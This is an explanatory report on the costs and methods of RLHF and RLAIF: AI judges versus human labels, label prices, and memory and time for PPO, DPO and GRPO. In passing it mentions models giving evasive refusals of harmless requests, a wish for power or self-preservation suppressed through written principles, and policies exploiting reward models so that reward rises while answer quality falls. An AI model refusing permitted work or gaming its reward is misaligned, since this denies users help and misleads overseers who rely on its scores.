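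Step-by-step reasoning brought this problem back. The judge had usually picked an answer by the end of its reasoning, so it gave that answer a probability close to 1 even when the case was unclear. The researchers clamped the labels, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 20–80% helped a little, and 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

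| Label for the preferred answer | Best gap in score |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

Limiting the judge's probabilities to 40–60% preserves which response it prefers but discards most of the information about its confidence, so a nearly certain judgment counts for no more than a mildly confident one. The smaller differences in reward probably also kept the policy from changing as much, since reinforcement learning weighs gains in reward against a penalty for drifting. A developer who copies the method with a reasoning judge but leaves out this step may get a noticeably worse model.

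### Changing the objective without new labels

Bai and colleagues also wanted to be able to change what the model is trained for without collecting new human labels. For example, once Anthropic decided that evasive stock refusals were a fault, its existing harmlessness labels rewarded the wrong behaviour, and correcting them would have meant giving crowdworkers new instructions and repeating the labelling. With an AI judge, the researchers could edit the principles and generate new labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same case but warns that a model may apply only the core meaning of a principle, while a varied group of people would catch more unusual cases.

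Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a 2023 post about its commercial assistant, reports that the company corrected judgmental or annoying models by adding principles that favored more proportionate responses. In Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, researchers used written principles to stop models from expressing subtler traits, such as a desire for power or self-preservation. The largest models could generalize from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

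To add a new principle, the developer must still run the judge again, retrain the reward model, repeat the reinforcement learning and have people check the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the preferences now come partly from whatever data the judge was trained on. Because the helpfulness labels still come from people, a change in what counts as a helpful answer would require new ones unless an AI judge took over that task too.

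Work by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI supports the complaint about human labels. Some annotators who ranked answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which didn't help people in other countries. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such a mistake often means relabelling or collecting new data. But they criticize Anthropic's principles for leaving the AI judge too much discretion over what counts as harmful. Anthropic had found that much longer and more specific principles tended to make training less effective.

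These findings are compatible because OpenAI split a detailed policy into short yes-or-no questions, rather than giving its judge one long principle, and combined the answers into a reward. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. A model trained on human safety labels scored 91.7 and refused more harmless requests. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to get the questions right.

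## Human labels and AI labels: a direct comparison and the prices paid

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a study done at Google, compared AI labels with human labels on the same pairs of answers, which Anthropic's results couldn't do. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model supplying some or all of the preference labels. The researchers took answer pairs that people had already labelled, had a model label them too, and trained one policy on each set of labels.

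### Google's test on three tasks

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. OpenAI had published 92,000 human comparisons for the summaries, and Anthropic's early RLHF project supplied more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. The policies and reward models all started from versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the study. The judge was PaLM 2 L, a much larger model from the same family that had been trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning.

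The judge compared two answers and gave a soft label, much as Anthropic's did. For summaries and helpfulness, it wrote out its reasoning first. For harmlessness, it saw two worked examples instead. The prompts contained no constitution, and the instruction for helpfulness was simply to choose the most helpful and honest response.

The order of the summaries affected the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which doubled the cost of each label. If a judge gives summary A 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, A's label is 60%. If a judge gives 80% to whichever summary comes first, A gets 80% and then 20%, which average to 50%. The bias cancels out,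 but the label favours neither summary.

With the best prompt for each task, the AI judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. People agree with each other on 73–77% of the summary comparisons. The 78% probably overstates the judge's agreement with people, because the researchers measured it only on pairs where the human rater was confident.

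Some common prompting techniques made the judge worse. With eight worked examples in the prompt, agreement on summaries fell to about 70%. Averaging 16 samples of reasoning also lowered agreement, to between 73% and 76%, although Anthropic had found a small gain from averaging five. A developer who copies a judge's prompt from another project should first check it against some human labels.

### Ties on two tasks and a gap on harmlessness

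For each prompt, three human evaluators then ranked the answers from the different policies. The baseline in the table is the model before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates of what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long.

| Share of evaluators' choices | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
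| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Human and AI feedback tied on both tasks. The average summary grew from 132 characters to 161 with human feedback and 164 with AI feedback, and this extra length accounted for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries. Correcting for length lowered both results by the same amount, so they remained tied.

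For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each answer separately and rated 88% harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the one trained with human feedback and 64% from the baseline. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it looks, because the human labels came from crowdworkers who had agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. More careful human labels might have done better. The measure also counts every refusal as harmless, however unhelpful.

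The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices on all three tasks, but the resulting policies were as good or better. On helpfulness, for example, these reward models were right 68% of the time, compared with 76% for those trained on human labels. A developer who tests only the reward model could also choose the worse set of AI labels. On summaries, a short prompt for the judge produced a reward model with 78% accuracy and a detailed prompt with reasoning produced one with 74%, but evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

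On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, training on either human or AI labels brought no meaningful improvement after the correction for length. In another trial, training on human and AI labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

### A judge as small as the policy

In the main test, a large model judged the summaries used to train a small policy, which is little help to a developer whose best model is the one being trained. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary task with PaLM 2 XS, a model the same size as the policy, as the judge. It agreed with human labels only 63% of the time, but evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time. The policy trained with the large judge was preferred 71% of the time, which was not significantly better, and after correcting for length both figures were 59%. The small judge differed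 from the policy in its training, because it had general instruction tuning while the policy had learned from Reddit summaries.

The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. In this version, which they call direct RLAIF, the judge reads each answer during reinforcement learning and grades it from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

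If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

Evaluators preferred this policy to the baseline 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpfulness. They also preferred its summaries to those of the policy trained with the small judge and a reward model 60% of the time. For helpfulness, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the model improved using its own feedback.

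Direct scoring skips labelling and reward model training, so there is no reward model to go out of date as the policy changes. But the judge must score every answer the policy generates, rather than label each pair once, and the researchers used the small judge here to reduce computation.

### What a label cost in 2023

Lee and colleagues also estimated the price of each kind of label for the summary task. For AI labels, they used OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4, with 830 tokens of prompt, 61 tokens of reasoning and two runs per pair:

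2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06.

For human labels, they used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 for every 50 words. A post and two summaries came to 304 words:

304 × $0.11 / 50 = $0.67.

The researchers acknowledge that this comparison leaves out training annotators, the higher pay of experts and setting up AI labelling. It also leaves out writing the answers and checking the labels. The researchers paid neither figure, since PaLM 2 made their AI labels and the human labels already existed.

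At these 2023 prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons that a model made for Constitutional AI would cost about $122,000 if people labeled them and $11,000 if GPT-4 did. Anthropic used people for the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which would cost another $91,000. Using GPT-4 for the harmlessness comparisons would cut the total cost by about half, from $213,000 to $102,000.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

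AI labels have become much cheaper since then. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. At those prices, the same 182,831 comparisons would cost at least about $183,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) finds a similar gap, but it compares an old human price with a current AI price. The human price is the total that Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project paid crowdworkers, about $60,000, divided by the number of conversations. The AI price covers writing the conversations as well as labelling them.

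*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models built with both human and AI labels, gives a lower, first-hand figure of $0.10 to $0.70 per human comparison. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked for about nine months, labelling 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that pace, 182,831 comparisons would take 14 to 21 months, so a small team may find the delay harder to accept than the price.

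Simpler labels cost less, whether they come from people or AI. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares people with GPT-5.2 at marking hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives the cost of labelling the opinions expressed in a text.

| Label | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two summaries, 2023 list prices | $0.67 | $0.06 |
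| Preference comparison, Lambert's 2026 figures | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 |
| Preference comparison, 2022 crowd pay and 2026 model prices | $1.30–$1.55 | $0.01–$0.02 |
| Preference comparison, Skywork's annotators | $0.10–$0.70 | not given |
| Hate speech in a comment, 2026 | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Opinions in a text, 2026 | £0.41 for three annotators | $0.0025–$0.36 |

The wide range in the last row comes from the choice of model. A model run on the developer's own hardware costs a quarter of a cent per text, but GPT-5.2 Pro, at about 10,000 tokens per text, costs nearly as much as three crowdworkers. A developer who uses the most expensive model as a judge and generates long reasoning with it may save little compared with hiring crowdworkers.

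Expertise has an even larger effect on the price of human labels. Recruiters advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Skywork's annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes for each comparison. At the lawyer's rate, a five-minute comparison would cost about $33.

### How developers buy human comparisons

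Most developers buy comparisons from a data company, under contracts like the six-week, $500,000 example described earlier. Lambert's *Preference Data* compares finding a supplier to getting scarce Nvidia chips, since both depend on whom the buyer knows. Suppliers often discount the first batches to attract customers. Standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which matters to anyone who wants to release an open model. Some suppliers have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

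The buyer and the supplier then agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in unusual cases. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and code, the buyer must reserve annotators weeks ahead and can't easily postpone the work if the model is late. Discarding early batches raises the price of each usable label. If the buyer throws out a fifth of the comparisons, each remaining one costs 25% more.

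Lambert's warning about unprepared teams comes from his time at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. His team there ran into this trouble the first time it bought comparisons, he recalls in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*.

A bigger first order would not have solved this, because the comparisons must include answers from the model as it changes during training. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 rounds, so later rounds could cover answers from newer versions, which did not exist when the first round began. An AI judge makes such rounds much easier, because the developer can label a new version's answers as soon as the model generates them.

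Meta later cut back on answers written by people. Interconnects quotes Thomas Scialom, who led Meta's post-training, as saying he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences instead. By the time of Llama 3.1, models wrote better answers than people on all but the most specialized topics, but Meta still needed people for comparisons and evaluation.

### The dispute over the total bill

Researchers disagree about whether developers spend more on human data or on computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang estimate that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of large data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and divided the total by the training cost of top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

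The revenue figure is uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote $870 million for Scale AI, while SemiAnalysis puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, which would raise the ratio. The data companies' sales also include work for other customers and for models that were never released, and excluding that work would lower the ratio.

The compute figure has a bigger problem, because it covers only the final training run of each model. Zhu and Kang state this openly, but a developer must also pay for experiments, failed runs and generated data. According to Denain and Wu, final runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing in 2024. Their later figures for two Chinese developers are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. If OpenAI's share held for all the models in the estimate, the ratio of labelling to research computing would be

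3.1 × 0.096 = 0.30.

With MiniMax's share, human data would cost 0.70 times as much as research computing. The two costs would be equal only if final runs made up 1/3.1, or 32%, of research computing, and none of the three companies comes close to that.

Zhu and Kang support their estimate with two smaller cases. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same assumed price, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

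These figures estimate what people would have charged, not what the developers paid. The paper applies the $100 price to examples labeled by a person, not to answers copied from another model. That price is far too high for an ordinary comparison. At $1 each, MiniMax's data would cost $140,000, less than a third of its computing cost. For a complete task with an automatic check of the result, $100 may be too low. Barber and Denain, who interviewed or corresponded with 18 people in and around the industry, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. The cost of human labels therefore depends largely on which kind of data a developer needs, and the price of expert tasks is a poor guide to the cost of RLHF.

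Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he guesses that the leading developers spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. He thinks progress would have been much the same without the last two doublings of expert data. He believes training tasks have improved mainly because developers know better which ones to build and use a lot of AI labour to build them.

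The host, Dwarkesh Patel, agreed that computing takes most of the money but said data still matter. He said oil is only about 1.5% of world output, yet the economy would stop without it. His point about the value of data is sound, but it does not support the claim that data cost more than computing.

More recent spending figures support Greenblatt's view on cost. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that developers should invest as much in data as in computing and expects them to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. But willdepue puts data companies' current sales at roughly $7 billion a year, while Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing alone in 2026.

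The balance between data and computing costs may be different for smaller companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes found that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, an average of $83 million each. In the yearlong periods that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. If their data spending was near the $83 million average, it was a large part of their budgets. A team that starts from a free model and does one cheap training run, as the SkyRL-SQL team did, could easily pay more for human examples than for computing.

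### Noise, shared bias and the remaining demand for people

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise here means errors that vary from rater to rater, and bias means errors that go in the same direction every time.

Noise is the easier problem to fix with money. Suppose that three raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right with probability

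0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

Learning from thousands of comparisons helps a reward model in a similar way, because unrelated mistakes partly cancel out. But three copies of one AI judge that all make the same mistakes are still right only 75% of the time, and more labels with those mistakes reinforce them in the reward model. In Google's test, sampling the judge's reasoning 16 times brought its labels no closer to the human labels.

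Developers can correct a bias they know about, as Lee and colleagues did by swapping the order of the answers. Several studies have found that models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is harder to correct. A developer who uses the same model to write and judge answers may reward that model's habits, with no labels from another source to check against. Human labels are less biased but not free of bias, since people also tend to favor long answers and answers that agree with them.

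Models have largely replaced people in writing answers, except on the hardest reasoning problems. Open recipes such as Tülu 3 use AI labels heavily for comparisons, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA has combined human comparisons from Scale AI with AI feedback in several of its models. Developers also need people to write benchmark questions and establish the correct answers. Lambert advises beginners to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human data later. He notes that nobody has studied whether human labels give a company finer control over a finished product.

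Some studies find that sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model gives the best results. In Skywork's project, which divided the work similarly, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and an automatic process handled tens of millions more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes most of the improvement to the human-verified pairs, a couple of percent of the data, although the largest measured gains came during the automatic stage. Adding 12 million pairs without such checking had almost no effect.

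Lee and colleagues consider trained human experts the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a bias passed on from the AI judge could do serious harm. Demand for such experts is growing. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists for AI companies, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to these contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Information.

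Buyers who pay for human labels may get AI labels instead. A researcher at a newer AI company told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors were not just using language models. Labels produced that way carry a model's biases, but the buyer still pays the human price for them.

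## Running the reinforcement learning stage on limited hardware

A developer who has bought or generated a set of comparisons still has to run the reinforcement learning, which takes much more memory and time than supervised fine-tuning of the same model. In *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) timed all three stages of an InstructGPT-style pipeline for a 13-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on eight graphics cards, training the reward model took 15 minutes, and reinforcement learning took 10.8 hours. Standard PPO is hard to fit on a small team's hardware even with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

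### One training step with four models

PPO holds four models in memory but updates only the policy and the value model, which predicts the final score of a half-written answer. The reward model and the reference model stay frozen.

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides each step into generation, preparation and learning. In generation, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, one token at a time. In preparation, the other three models each read the finished answers in a single pass. Suppose one of the prompts is the question about the wine stain. The reward model gives the answer 1.4, and the value model predicted 0.9 after the first sentence. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the rest of the answer did 0.5 better than predicted. This difference is called the advantage, A.

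In the learning stage, PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For each token it maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, set ε to 0.2. With that setting, a good token that had a 10% probability earns nothing extra for rising above 12%, so one batch can't change the policy too much. The value model also learns from its error, and the next step starts with new answers.

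### The memory sum

A frozen model needs only its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. A model in training needs about 16:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| Gradient (the direction of the next correction) | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Two running averages kept by the Adam optimizer | 8 |

The 32-bit copy is there because single updates are often so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the total is

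2 × 7 × 16 + 2 × 7 × 2 = 224 + 28 = 252 GB.

This leaves out activations (the intermediate results a network keeps while it computes gradients) and the working memory for generation. Even so, it would fill more than three 80 GB cards.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, report a much lower figure of 111.8 GB for the models in standard PPO with Llama 7B. Theirs is the memory on each card of an eight-card machine. Their software split the optimizer's data across the eight cards but kept full copies of the weights and gradients on every card. Under the assumptions above, each card would hold

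14 × 4 + (14 × 12) / 8 + 14 × 2 = 56 + 21 + 28 = 105 GB,

where 14 is the number of billions of parameters in training, and also in the two frozen models. The remaining gap of about 7 GB is unsurprising, because the researchers could not fit standard PPO on their machine and scaled up their figure from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their estimate of another 101.3 GB for activations is less certain for the same reason.

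Splitting the weights and gradients as well would reduce the memory for the models to 252 / 8 = 31.5 GB per card, but the cards would have to exchange more data. An eight-card machine can therefore hold standard PPO for a 7B model, but fitting it on one to four cards is harder.

A smaller reward model also saves memory. Yao and colleagues' examples pair the policy with a reward model of 350 million parameters. If the value model is that small too, the total falls from 252 GB to 132 GB. Developers can instead move the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory, which is cheaper but slower to access. This takes the 32-bit copy and the running averages, 12 bytes per parameter, off the GPUs and cuts the original 252 GB to 84 GB. Hu and colleagues list PPO for a 7B model on four RTX 4090s, consumer cards with 24 GB each, among the set-ups that OpenRLHF supports.

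### Why writing the answers takes so long

In a 2024 profile of a 7B Llama 2 model on A100 cards, Hu and colleagues found that generation took 80% of the training time. Generation accounts for a much smaller share of the computation, about 20% in a benchmark by Yao and colleagues.

A model takes longer to write an answer than to read one because it can read a finished answer in one pass but has to run 256 times to write 256 tokens. Each run moves all 14 GB of weights from the card's memory to its processors. An A100 moves about 2 terabytes a second, so each token takes roughly 7 milliseconds, and the processors are idle for most of that time. One pass over the weights can produce the next token for many answers at once, but each answer in progress needs its own memory, and the other three models may already occupy most of the card's memory.

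Better software has reduced the share of time spent on generation since that profile. In OpenRLHF's benchmark, generation took 263 of 471 seconds (56%) for a 7B model on 16 cards. It took 69% of the time in the researchers' tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat. In HybridFlow, generation and policy training together took 58.9% of the time, so generation alone took less.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OPPO*, found that GPU use during generation was still below 40% on three types of hardware. One reason is that a batch has to wait for its longest answer. Their system starts a few more prompts than it needs, trains on the answers that finish first, and carries the others over to the next step. It also passes each answer to the reward model in pieces, so scoring begins before the answer is complete.

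In four tests, these changes raised GPU utilization from 36–51% to 67–74% and made training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast, with about the same final rewards. The longest run, with a 3B model on eight A100s, fell from 13,000 minutes to 5,200. DeepSpeed-Chat's 2023 figures imply a price of about $4 per GPU-hour, which would cut the cost of that run from about $7,000 to $2,800.

DeepSpeed-Chat's headline figure is far lower, at $132 and 4.1 hours for the reinforcement learning stage of a 6.7B model on eight A100s. That covers one pass through about 132,000 prompts with answers of 256 tokens each. A developer who needs longer answers or more passes can expect to pay more.

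### Adapters on one shared model

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the extra memory needed for training by freezing the model and training small additions to it. For each large weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. Only B and A need gradients and optimizer data. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. With the rank of 128 that Santacroce and colleagues used, B and A together have about 1 million, or 6% as many.

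PPO with adapters still loads four full models, while Hydra-PPO loads only one. Hydra-PPO starts by fine-tuning a single network with two outputs, a next-token prediction and a reward score. It then adds one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. With both adapters switched off, the same network serves as the reference model and the reward model.

| Llama 7B, per 80 GB card | PPO with adapters | Hydra-PPO |
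|---|---|---|
| Memory for models | 53.2 GB | 15.9 GB |
| Memory for activations | 12.5 GB | 52.8 GB |
| Answers processed at once | 1 | 4 |
| Time per answer | 18.75 s | 6.47 s |

The researchers used the freed memory for larger batches, which cut the time per answer by 65%. Almost all of the time saved was in generation.

Hydra-PPO's answers were also better at this size. With GPT-4 as the judge, its average win rate against the other methods was 55.5%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary PPO with adapters and 48.6% for supervised fine-tuning. On a 1.3B model, ordinary PPO with adapters did better, with 56.6% to Hydra-PPO's 52.3%. The researchers suspect that a small network has too little capacity to be both a language model and a reward model. Sharing the network also restricts the fine-tuning data to comparisons. On Llama 7B, a still smaller version with one adapter for both the policy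 and the value model did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

The experiments do not show how adapters compare with training all the weights, because the researchers considered standard PPO too expensive to run. Later work has combined adapters with compressed weights. *QeRL* (2025) reports reinforcement learning on a 32B model using a single 80 GB GPU. It also reports results on mathematics comparable to those from training all the weights.

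### DPO: no reward model and no generation

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from the same objective as RLHF. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective is known:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

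Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting this difference into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · [ log( π(y_p|x) / π_ref(y_p|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ] )

where y_p is the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training raises the first logarithm to 2 and lowers the second to −3. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log sigmoid(0.5) = 0.47. The policy has in effect become its own reward model.

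The memory sum now has one model in training and one frozen:

7 × 16 + 7 × 2 = 126 GB,

or half of what PPO needs. With adapters and compressed weights it can be far less. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) reports DPO on a 7B Mistral model with one 40 GB card.

Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO trains the policy only on the pairs in the dataset, so training doesn't correct new faults that appear in the policy's own answers as it changes. A developer can collect new pairs from the updated model, but must then generate and label answers again. DPO also doesn't produce a separate reward model for scoring other answers.

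Using DPO instead of PPO may cause only a small loss in quality for ordinary chat. Hu and colleagues trained a 7B model with each method on largely the same data, then had GPT-4 compare the results with the fine-tuned starting model on 160 prompts. PPO won 63.5% of the time and DPO 60.1%. The standard error was 3.8 points for each, so the difference could be due to chance, and PPO's answers were also 12% longer. On reasoning tasks, Yan and colleagues cite earlier work in which PPO did better. DPO's simplicity has made it a common choice in open recipes such as Tülu 3.

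### GRPO: several answers instead of a value model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the value model. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and their average score replaces the value model's estimate. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

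If four answers about the wine stain score 1.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.39. The best answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and the worst gets −1.0. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so GRPO gives the good and bad sentences in that answer equal credit. If all the answers score the same, their advantages are zero and their scores don't change the policy.

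The policy is the only model in training, and the reward and reference models are frozen:

7 × 16 + 2 × 7 × 2 = 140 GB.

Some developers also drop the reference model and the drift penalty to save memory, as in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025). The penalty matters more in RLHF, where it limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model, than in mathematics, where a program checks the answer.

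| Method for a 7B model | In training | Frozen | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value | reward, reference | 252 GB |
| GRPO | policy | reward, reference | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check and no drift penalty | policy | none | 112 GB |

GRPO uses less memory than PPO but generates more text, which is the slow part of the process. Lambert notes that developers often use far more answers per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. GRPO should suit a team that is short of memory but can wait, though it may not suit one whose main problem is the length of each run.

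The cheapest recent example uses a program to check the answers. In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) trained a 7B model on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. This took 7.3 hours on one RTX 5090 consumer card and cost $4.71. The model averaged 43.0% on six tests, against 42.1% for six released models trained from the same base, the cheapest of which cost an estimated $54. They compressed the gradients and the optimizer's data, and replaced the 32-bit copy of the weights with half a byte per weight that records the rounding error.

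The run used no reward, reference or value model, and its memory use peaked at 22.5 GiB on a 32 GB card. An uncompressed 7B reward model would add about 13 GiB and would not fit, so preference training on the same card would need a smaller or compressed reward model.

### Renting cards for part of each step

A developer who rents cards for the whole run pays for them even when they sit idle. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses serverless computing, in which the developer pays for each component only while it runs. The system predicts the length of each answer from the previous pass through the data and groups prompts with similar predicted answer lengths, so that some cards finish early and can be released. It also adjusts the number of copies of the policy at each step, and processes a prompt only once when the policy will write several answers to it.

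On 16 L40S cards, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, training was up to 1.35 times as fast and up to 44.8% cheaper than with the same system without these features. The researchers could not afford a larger test, so they simulated one with bigger Llama models on a cluster of up to 160 H100s. The simulation covered only generation and gave an average speed-up of 1.23 times and a saving of 38.7%.

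The reported saving is in card-seconds rather than dollars. For a developer who rents cards, saving money depends on a provider that charges by the second without a higher rate for that flexibility. A university group that owns its cards would gain some speed, but releasing a card early would save the group money only if someone else could use that card.

### Unstable training and failed runs

The figures above are for runs that worked. Santacroce and colleagues describe PPO's results as highly inconsistent. On questions from Stack Exchange, their models often learned to repeat their answers, and ordinary PPO with adapters still did so after several attempts. They needed several tries to find workable settings for the version with a single adapter. For every run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward before any obvious breakdown, so someone had to watch the training curves.

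Hu and colleagues list eleven adjustments they use to keep PPO stable. For example, they start the value model from the reward model's weights, hold the policy fixed at first while the value model trains, and give the value model a learning rate 18 times the policy's. None of these steps takes much compute, but a newcomer has to know about them.

Changing the settings does not always prevent a collapse. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on two Qwen3 models kept collapsing. The researchers tried smaller updates, larger fine-tuning batches and fewer cut-off answers, and one change made a 14B model collapse sooner. They reported the best version from before each collapse. Sometimes repeating a failed run with the same settings works. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026)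 describes runs in which a 3B model's stated confidence stayed at about 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. Most of the repeat runs were normal, and the researchers used those for their results. A developer who can afford only one run would not know whether its result was typical.

Some failures are hard to notice. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In addition, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when 500 were used. Verma's rewards came from programs that check answers. A developer using a learned reward model has no such check and needs people or another model to read the answers.

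Large companies have the same trouble, and it costs them more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* that faults on Huawei's hardware often appear only after long training, and that different causes can produce similar symptoms. They reproduced the faults on an eighth to half of the usual number of chips by using cut-down versions of the large models.

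The time and money lost to a mistake depend largely on the length of the run. Ten failed runs at DeepSpeed-Chat's price would cost $1,320 and take 41 hours on one machine. A failure in the 13,000-minute run would take nine days to discover if it showed up only at the end. Small teams therefore have good reason to start with DPO or short runs, even if PPO might eventually give a slightly better model.

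AI agents have begun to do some of the engineering. Chung and Du gave an agent the goal of training a competitive 7B model on one card, and it found the memory-saving methods in PocketRL and wrote the original code. The researchers then repeated the experiments with more models and more runs. The agent could measure its progress by accuracy on mathematics problems, but an agent tuning an RLHF run would have to rely on the reward model's score, which can keep rising as the answers get worse.

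## Tülu 3 and later open recipes: post-training on a smaller budget

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, published a complete post-training recipe in November 2024, with its data, code and finished models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Ai2 later added the 405-billion-parameter version. The recipe used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The preference data contained no human labels.

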